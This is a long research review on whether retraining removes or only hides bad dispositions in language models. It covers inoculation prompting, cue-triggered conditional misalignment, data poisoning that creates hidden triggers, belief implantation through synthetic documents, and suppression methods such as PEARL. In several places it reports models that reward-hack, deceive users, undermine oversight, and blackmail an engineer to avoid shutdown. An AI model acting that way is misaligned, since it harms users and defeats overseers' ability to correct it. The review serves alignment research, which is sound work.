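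*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the technique with mathematics problems whose answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them learns both habits. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed. Similarly, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code almost eliminated emergent misalignment on ordinary prompts, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

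Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising. In a simplified case where the model makes one choice, each training step raises the score for the trained answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a model would answer in Spanish 1 percent of the time without the instruction and 95 percent with it, the push towards Spanish is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, which is about 20 times weaker. Training with the instruction therefore puts little pressure on the model's general behaviour, because the instruction already leads it to answer in Spanish.

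Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer a different explanation. They found that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a habit from spreading to conversations without that prompt. The model has then learned the habit but tied it to the prompt. If Tan and colleagues are right, inoculation prevents the model from learning a bad disposition. On Riché and Warncke's account, the model can still learn the disposition but show it only when a cue is present.

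There is evidence for both accounts. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo instruction, worded much like a real one but without mentioning flawed code, did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced misalignment from about 7 percent to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent in three models. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present, whereas a purely conditional habit should have returned in full.

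### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Other experiments support the idea of a hidden disposition more strongly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The trained model behaved well without a system prompt, but became misaligned when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code reacted this way.

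Researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions included an unusual formatting instruction. When the researchers later asked the model its name using the same format, it said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then gave ten new models the same training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of these models seldom or never gave Hitler's name without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

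The prompt alone doesn't explain this, because models trained without the prompt never called themselves Hitler when given it later. In this case, inoculation made the behaviour rarer in ordinary use but more reliable with the right cue.

Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", made some models adopt the Hitler persona again. But with a different inoculation prompt, only the prompt itself and close paraphrases had this effect, so it is hard to predict how wide a range of prompts will trigger the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that negating its inoculation prompt, which contains an invented word, often still produces misaligned behaviour.

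*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those in the inoculated training examples. It also finds that this similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than measures based only on the prompt's text.

Training that suppresses a bad answer may also fail to teach the model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims about mathematics. A good answer has to reject the claim and give the right result, but inoculation prompting rarely taught the models to do that.

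### Training on a model's own answers

In most of these experiments, another model had written the bad answers. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own answers, which researchers call *on-policy* training. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues asked models for deliberately wrong trivia answers, then trained each model on either its own answers or another model's. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

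| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

GPT-4.1 was trained on a slightly different dataset and prompt, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. Training each model on its own answers clearly helped DeepSeek-V3.1, helped GPT-4.1 somewhat and barely helped Qwen3-32B. In a separate test with insecure code written for teaching, this training reduced GPT-4.1's conditional misalignment from 8.0 percent to zero.

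This partial help fits the idea that surprising training answers drive the change. A model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so it has less to learn from them. When the researchers grouped training answers by how surprising they were to DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment with the cue present rose from 0.2 percent for the least surprising group to 8.7 percent for the second most surprising, then dipped slightly for the most surprising.

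Including written reasoning in the training data may help too. DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers from a model that reasoned before replying. Its rate was 6.3 percent when it was trained on the answers alone and 3.1 percent when the reasoning was included. The reasoning usually gives a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, for instance that the user wants to play a game.

These results help to explain why inoculation prompting worked well at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning with written reasoning and found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. They measured this reduction with the inoculation prompt removed, so it doesn't show how the models would have behaved with the prompt present. When they added the prompt to finished transcripts and fine-tuned a model on those, it did not prevent misalignment. They say Anthropic has begun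 to use inoculation prompting in training Claude.

### When clean data creates a trigger

Adding good examples can make a hidden behaviour stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, first showed this with a harmless habit. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to speak only German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that a normal copy had written for other users. A new copy trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

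Without the extra clean lists, the training data fit both a link between the hidden signal and Michael and a link between the signal and number lists in general. Training favours the link with number lists, which has no effect in an ordinary chat. When the clean lists are included, the task alone no longer predicts the signal, so the model links it to the name. Clarke and colleagues compare this to the Rescorla–Wagner model of learning, in which signals that always occur together compete for the same association.

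They also describe the effect with a formula for L, the share of the habit that the model picks up in chats that mention Michael:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The similarity between the two kinds, q, runs from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 percent. With 100,000 very similar clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76 percent. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), adding more does not change L.

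The effect also occurred with misalignment, but it was smaller. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt. With that prompt, 6.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When they replaced 80 percent of the examples with clean answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7 percent with the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5 percent with the normal prompt. The rates with the inoculation prompt are averages of the highest rate that each of three runs reached during training, so the final models may have been less misaligned.

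A developer who tested only the reward-hacking examples would therefore have found little wrong with them. Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built data, and did not test whether adding clean data in a later stage of training has the same effect. The 10,000 good conversations in the GPT-4o experiment made things much better, so it would be wrong to conclude that corrective training usually makes things worse.

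Adding clean answers to prompts that contain the cue teaches a model that the cue does not matter, but adding them to prompts without it can have the opposite effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, replacing up to half of the bad answers under an inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened the unwanted behaviour under that prompt in every setting.

### How well test models represent deployed ones

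Researchers deliberately give some models a fault and call them *model organisms*, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. Such models are useful because their makers know what the fault is and where it came from. But a fault installed in an afternoon of fine-tuning may differ from one that develops over months of ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that what researchers find inside such a model depends strongly and unpredictably on how they trained it.

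The insecure code dataset is also unusually concentrated. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models showed no misalignment on the standard questions, but they deceived users and undermined oversight more often. Emergent misalignment in deployed models might therefore look more like a false report that a task is finished than like praise for Nazis.

The experiments differ from real deployment in ways that make their results look too reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues knew that their models had learned from code, so they knew which cue to try. The developer of a deployed model has far more data to consider and may not know that any of it was bad. Schreiber and Goldstein found more emergent misalignment in larger models, so experiments on small ones may underestimate it. The most realistic of these studies, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that a large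 amount of misalignment remained on agentic tests.

These rates are not reliable estimates for deployed models, because a figure such as 22.3 percent depends on the dataset, the eight questions and the cue, and changing any of these can change the figure severalfold. The experiments are much better evidence about testing. Several models from different companies passed a standard test but failed a slightly altered one, and even one such case shows that passing the standard test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

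## Training that changes a model more deeply, and how depth is measured

A model can answer ordinary questions well and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that first made it misbehave. Developers who want to change a disposition rather than hide it need deeper training and a way to check that it worked. The most detailed checks so far concern factual claims, because researchers can implant a falsehood that a model would not otherwise believe and then trace its effects.

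### One false claim in three tests

Slocum and colleagues implant claims in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and test each claim for generality, robustness and internal representation.

The test of generality uses tasks that never state the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven. Another model judges whether each answer fits 450°F or 350°F better, and the researchers discard ambiguous answers.

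To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its recent training included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find mistakes in a text that agreed with the implanted claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. In another test, they had Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, reason for longer. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Across six implanted claims, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

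For the third test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations for 200 true and false statements. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and p is the probability that the statement is true. The researchers then apply it to statements such as "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes bake at 350°F". If the implanted claim has taken the place of the old one, the probe labels the first statement true and the second false.

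A stricter test checks for any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included another 20 true claims without implanting them. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Because some implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognizing which claims had been implanted.

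### Prompts, direct edits and synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds where the network links a subject to a fact and overwrites that link in the weights. The third method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trains the model on articles, textbook passages and other invented documents that treat the claim as true. They used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

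| Method | Tasks that never state the claim | Under challenge | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Model usually applies the claim | Model often abandons it | Usually labels it true |
| Direct editing | Model seldom applies it | Model seldom defends it | Seldom labels it true |
| Synthetic documents | Model usually applies it | Model usually keeps it | Usually labels it true |

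Even for synthetic documents, the results were much weaker for claims that contradict basic knowledge.

A prompt does not change the weights, so the model keeps what it learned about 350°F and can revert to it. Direct editing changes the weights, but it works best on short sentences with one subject and one object. The researchers had to split each claim's background into dozens of such sentences, and the model often failed to connect them into a coherent account.

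Documents seem to work because they are varied. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer instructions, the model answered direct questions about the claim almost as well and did much worse on tasks that depended on it indirectly. Direct questions are therefore a poor test of depth. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the same gap in its early experiments, where models reliably stated implanted beliefs when asked but often did not apply them in later tasks.

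The model might also be pretending to believe the claims. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an untrained copy to pretend that each claim was true. The copy did this well on simple questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its own reasoning, whereas the model trained on documents kept answering as if the claims were true. This is evidence against simple pretence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that role-play remains a concern, and that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is about as hard as checking whether it holds any other.

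### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims they tried to implant by plausibility. Claims about events after the model's training data ended were the easiest to implant. Blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were the hardest, and the model accepted them in some tests but rejected them in others.

The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. It explained around 60 percent of the variation on most tests. Blatant falsehoods also needed more documents. With the same amount of training, the model endorsed one such falsehood 80 percent of the time when trained on 40,000 different documents, but 50 percent of the time when trained on 2,000 documents repeated.

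A likely reason is that many other facts a model has learned depend on basic knowledge, while far fewer depend on the baking temperature of a cake. For example, under the inverse square law, the Earth's pull at the Moon, about 60 Earth radii away, is 1/60² of its strength at the surface. Under an inverse cube law it would be 1/60³, which is 60 times weaker. An orbit at the same distance would take √60, or nearly eight, times as long, so the Moon would need about seven months to circle the Earth instead of one. A model that has retained the correct length of a month can find this contradiction when asked to look for errors.

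The probes showed a similar pattern. The strict probe detected most implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the probe detected, because the probe may have responded partly to traces of the synthetic documents' style. Those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

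### False facts supplied in a prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new round of training for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact before each document, and then gave the model facts it had never seen.

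An ordinary model often uses such a fact but attributes it to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as belief only if the model used the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, 9 percent of the original model's answers met this standard, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

The new beliefs were shallower than those from training on a single fact. The model gave them up more often when a user questioned its answer and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Facts about recent events were among the hardest to implant here, although they were the easiest for Slocum and colleagues. The model had no knowledge of those events, so it tended to cite the prompt as its source.

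The researchers also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the network into the words they push the model towards. In the original model, false facts brought up words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, false facts brought up these words no more than true facts did.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using a fact without citing the prompt. The model's scores on the measure of belief rose, but the reward was almost the same as that measure. A model can earn the reward by no longer mentioning the prompt, even if it doesn't treat the fact as knowledge, so Sutradhar and Roger warn that the higher scores are less trustworthy. Developers who trained a model directly on tests of its values would have the same problem.

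### Documents about well-behaved AI

If documents can implant facts, they might also shape how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion words and word fragments. Their training text differed only in its material about AI. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the text was invented documents about AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

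The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written training documents about situations similar to those in about two-thirds of the scenarios, but not the rest. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
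|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of them described an AI that considered the harmful option and explained why it rejected it.

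All four models then received the same further training, which included about 176,000 safety examples. The model with good examples kept its advantage. On the questions with matching documents, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from bad examples disappeared, and the model that had read about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This may be because a model that has learned to recognize bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

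The good examples can be added late in pretraining. When they were added in the last 1 percent, the final model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time without the instruction, compared with 13.2 percent when they were present throughout. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

These results show that pretraining can still influence a model after safety training, but the conditions favoured the method. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than completing a long task in which nobody points out the ethical question. The safety training also mainly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking, so it was not a strong competing influence on these questions.

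In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The company added 230,000 documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI after pretraining, then trained the models to reason. Good examples still helped on the two-option questions, though less than in the smaller models. Good and bad examples showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations or in tests where the model acted as an agent. In conversations, models trained on either kind did as well as or better than models trained on neither, so part of the benefit may come from making the subject of alignment more prominent in the model.

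OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its experiment cannot show whether the documents would have made safety training more effective, which is the main benefit *Alignment Pretraining* claims. The experiment does suggest that good answers to written dilemmas are weak evidence about how a model will act.

### Safety pretraining and its transfer to other models

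Developers can also rewrite the pretraining text. For SafeLM-1.7B, a small model, they rephrased moderately unsafe web pages with more context and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models could acquire SafeLM's safety without repeating its pretraining.

They used SafeLM as a teacher for SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. The student wrote its own answers, and at each word the researchers compared its probabilities with the teacher's. They trained the student to reduce

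Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the probability the student gives to the next word v, and q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose the student has begun a harmful answer and gives a harmful next word a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.01. Treating all other words as one, the sum is 0.6 × log(60) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.99), or about 2.1, which is a strong push away from the harmful word. If the student had learned from the teacher's answers instead, it would seldom have met this situation, because the teacher would not have begun that way.

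The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests before and after further training on school mathematics problems. General ability is the average score on four tests. All the models had also received ordinary safety training.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with safety pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, without a teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
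| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, taught by a teacher with only ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

All five models looked safe before the mathematics training. Only SafeLM and the student model it taught using the student's own answers stayed fairly safe afterwards, so the low rates at the start were a poor measure of how deeply training had changed each model.

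Safety pretraining greatly reduced general ability. SafeLM scored 26.6 percent on a test with four options per question and 21.1 percent on one with five, barely better than guessing. It may be safe partly because it is too weak to produce a useful harmful answer. The student's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since the student kept its general ability and still lost much less of its safety than the model without a teacher.

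The transfer was incomplete. With Llama-3-8B as the student, 11.9 percent of answers were harmful after mathematics training, compared with 16.7 percent without the teacher. The researchers also replaced some of the mathematics problems with harmful examples and tested the SmolLM2 models on a different set of dangerous questions. With 10 percent harmful examples, the student gave harmful answers 51 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the model without a teacher. At 20 percent and above, the student had no advantage. SafeLM itself was much safer, giving harmful answers 23 percent of the time when 20 percent of the examples were harmful, so safety pretraining gave it some protection that the student did not acquire.

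### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Slocum's tests challenge a model with prompts but leave its weights unchanged, whereas training on the mathematics problems changed them. In the 2026 preprint *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues used further training to measure depth. They gave models a bad behaviour, suppressed it by several methods, and measured how much training was needed to bring it back.

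In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on insecure code until 29.5 percent of its answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers reduced this to 3.6 percent. A short round of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.75 percent. The difference grew when the researchers trained the corrected models on insecure code again. After 6,000 examples, the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning gave misaligned answers 17.4 percent of the time, while the one corrected by reinforcement learning still did so less than 1 percent of the time. After 18,000 examples, the second model's rate had reached only 3.2 percent.

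He and colleagues also proposed a form of reinforcement learning called PEARL. In the ordinary version they used, a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its score, μ is the group's average and σ is the spread of the scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Once nearly every answer to a prompt is good, the scores are all alike and the model learns almost nothing more from it.

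PEARL also has the model continue some answers from partway through a bad one that the misaligned model wrote earlier. If the model recovers in two of eight attempts, and recovery scores 1 and failure 0, then the mean μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.43. Each recovery therefore has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The model learns to stop after a bad beginning. Ordinary safety training often doesn't teach this because it mainly changes the first few words of an answer.

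In models corrected with PEARL, the rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions stayed at or near zero however much insecure code the researchers added. Each test had 800 answers, so a rate of 0.13 percent is one misaligned answer. Models with conditional misalignment can also pass these ordinary questions, so the result shows that the general misbehaviour was hard to bring back but doesn't rule out that some cue would trigger it.

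Reinforcement learning did not always do better than supervised fine-tuning. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint planted in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B from 70.3 to 6.0 percent, ordinary reinforcement learning to 6.3 percent and PEARL to 1.7 percent. After further training on unrelated reasoning problems, the rates rose to 11.5, 12.7 and 3.8 percent. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning failed unless supervised fine-tuning came first. When the researchers retrained that model on more cheating data, the correction from supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL's. Direct examples may easily correct a simple link between a hint and an answer, while a general tendency may require practice in a wider range of situations.

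### Teaching a model reasons

Anthropic's research suggests that the content of training matters as well as the method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from acting badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model had behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the good answers also discussed the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

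In a different dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on about 3 million words and word fragments of this material had the same effect as training on 85 million from dilemmas like those in the tests. It also improved behaviour more in a broader set of automated tests, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to handle one kind of scenario.

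The experiments do not fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answers' quality. Claude produced the advice by rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, a document about the character and values Anthropic wants it to have. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice or both.

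Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI characters. A large set of these documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment with smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI's documents had much less effect, but they described other scenarios and no safety training followed them.

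The new values seemed to be tied partly to the Claude character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". A model can state what Claude is supposed to value without being equally disposed to act on it.

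OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. It reports that the models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used in training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

### From facts to values

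A model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F still tries to help a user who asks for code to control an oven. The training has changed its belief about baking but not its disposition to help. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated facts, and that safety work may require changing values or whole systems of belief.

Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, which can keep the hacking from causing broader misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether teaching a model this beforehand would have the same effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then passed the behavioural tests of belief depth. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related tasks and defended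 it under challenge.

Next, they used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 on ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. After learning to cheat, models not trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the implanted belief had not reduced misalignment and may have increased it. An inoculation prompt during the same training did prevent the broader misalignment in models not trained on the documents.

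Synthetic documents did have an effect in another experiment, where Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 of them to link reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. Learning to cheat did not normally make the model more consequentialist, but it did after the model was trained on these documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character that a model learns in pretraining. This resembles the difficulty of implanting an inverse cube law, but the tests of belief depth detected the weakness only in the inverse cube case.

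They studied one model and one set of coding problems, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked. But *Alignment Pretraining* also found that training on examples of good behaviour throughout pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment. A developer who wants to know whether a value has changed would therefore need to train copies of the model further, on both harmless and harmful data, and see how each copy behaves when it isn't asked about its values.

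## How far the human and machine cases correspond

No study appears to have measured former extremists and retrained models on a common scale, so any comparison between them is an inference from two separate literatures.

| Question | Former extremists and cult members | Retrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| What came first? | Life outside the group for people who joined, and the group itself for people raised in it | Pretraining on text by many kinds of author |
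| What did the correction change? | Activity, often belief, and automatic responses less reliably | Answers to prompts like the training data, and sometimes much more |
| What remained? | Unwanted reactions, old friendships, skills | Abilities, and in some models a tendency to misbehave on certain prompts |
| What brings it back? | Old cues, old associates and probably stress | Cues in the prompt, and further training |
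| How often? | In most studies, courts convict 1 to 5 percent of terrorism again; nobody knows how common residual reactions are | From almost none to tens of percent of answers, depending on the model and prompt |
| How does anyone know? | Interviews, autobiographies and court records | Repeated tests, measurements inside the network, and retraining |

The human and machine columns look most alike on "what remained", but partly because that phrase is broad enough to cover both a man's goose bumps at the sight of a swastika and a network's ability to count letters.

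### Researchers who compare people with models

Research on language offers the closest thing to a common measure. Children adopted from abroad often lose their first language and have no conscious memory of it. Yet Korean-born adults who grew up in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated this experience by training speech recognition models on one language and then switching them abruptly to another.

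A model trained on German and then on French soon recognized German barely better than if it had ignored the audio. It became about as accurate in French as a model trained only on French (93.6 against 93.7 percent). But when researchers retrained it on German, it reached their target in 14 percent fewer steps than the French-only model. It was also faster than a model that had started with English, so having learned another language before French does not fully explain the advantage.

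The traces of German were mainly in the lowest layers, which process sound before the network distinguishes the units of speech. Plantinga and colleagues think these layers resist change because the higher layers depend on them, while later training can overwrite the higher layers more easily. If something similar were true of extremism, a former member might lose the ideology and keep simpler associations, as Jackson did. But the study didn't examine values, and a 14 percent saving in relearning a language doesn't show how strongly an old hatred persists. The researchers also acknowledge that their models don't mature as children do.

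Two papers make looser comparisons. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) relates forgetting in language models to the distinction psychologists draw between information a person has stored and information they can currently retrieve. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin, Cyron and colleagues compare training a model to bringing up a child. They argue that values added after pretraining are only superficial, and propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I". For example, a model would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also teaches it to care for the land.

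Aydin and colleagues report no experiment, and they caution against relying too much on human analogies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, examples of well-behaved AI helped almost as much when they came only at the end of pretraining. This result fits poorly with the comparison with childhood, which implies that values have to come early. None of these three works discusses people who leave extremist groups.

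### Early learning and later bad influences

Two claims about what returns after retraining are easy to confuse. The elasticity argument is that a model tends to return to what it learned first, in pretraining. Research on conditional misalignment instead concerns a bad influence that came later and partly survived correction.

If the first claim applied to people, someone raised in a cult would struggle to shed the group's teaching because it came first, while someone who joined a movement as an adult would tend to return to the person they were before. The second claim fits the adult recruit better, since the movement came later and still had a lasting effect.

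Experiments on models support both claims, with different evidence for each. Safety-trained models that had never been trained on insecure code began answering harmful requests again after harmless further training, which fits elasticity. The coding cue brought out misaligned answers only in models that had been trained on insecure code, including those later corrected, so the misalignment that returned came from that later training.

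The later influence may still depend on the earlier learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only with certain cues. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who co-wrote that study, describes a misaligned model as a mixture of the old helpful persona and several misaligned ones. If the model learned those characters in pretraining, the insecure code only made them more likely to appear. Similarly, a movement may give a recruit new targets for an anger that dates from childhood.

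Pretraining also differs from a cult upbringing in the range of views it includes. A child in a closed group may hear only one view of the world. A model in pretraining is trained on text by believers, their critics and people with no interest in the subject, so it has no single doctrine to return to.

A model whose pretraining text was one-sided would be a closer match to the human case. *Alignment Pretraining* tested a mild version, a model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI. After safety training, this model did better than one trained on ordinary text. In that experiment, at least, the bad effects of the early text did not return.

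### Overlay and replacement as stages

Whether correction hides an old response or replaces it may depend on how long training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, taught small models an artificial grammar with several interchangeable rules for expressing each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these rules.

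The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but they still correctly interpreted text in a prompt that contained those rules. This ability lasted for far more training steps before it too declined. Similarly, a model trained on English and French stopped producing French within 100 steps of English-only training. At that point it could recover French immediately, but after much more English training it relearned French far more slowly.

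Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how the weights move. With the training method they used, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If every step goes in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of ηt in t steps. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

d/η for steady movement, and (d/η)² for random movement.

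On one account, training suppresses a behaviour directly, while the internal representation behind it slowly erodes through accumulated noise. If so, halving the learning rate should double the time it takes to suppress the behaviour but quadruple the time it takes to lose the representation. Experiments at three learning rates fit this prediction.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) gives another example of the first stage. A model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained it on half of the old data, and it again scored nearly 100 percent on the other half. The retraining did not include that half, so the information about it must have remained in the model.

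The two stages of retraining correspond only partly to the case of Carter, who left his group but needed nine years to unlearn hate. A person goes on learning after leaving, but a released model's weights usually stay fixed, so if developers stop training at the first stage, the model stays there. The experiments also concern grammar, languages and factual knowledge, and Luo and colleagues found the delay only in some of their tests on larger models for programming. Nobody has shown that a disposition to cause harm erodes in this way.

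### Cues, stress and further training

The human and machine cases are most alike in how responses depend on cues. In both, a response can disappear in one setting and return in another, and the cue can be trivial. The beer drinkers' reactions depended partly on a pencil and clipboard, and GPT-4o's on a Python template. Dubiński and colleagues found another harmless cue when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model behaved well on the usual questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned preparing materials for a class and the prompt resembled the training examples. With the same prompt, the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent.

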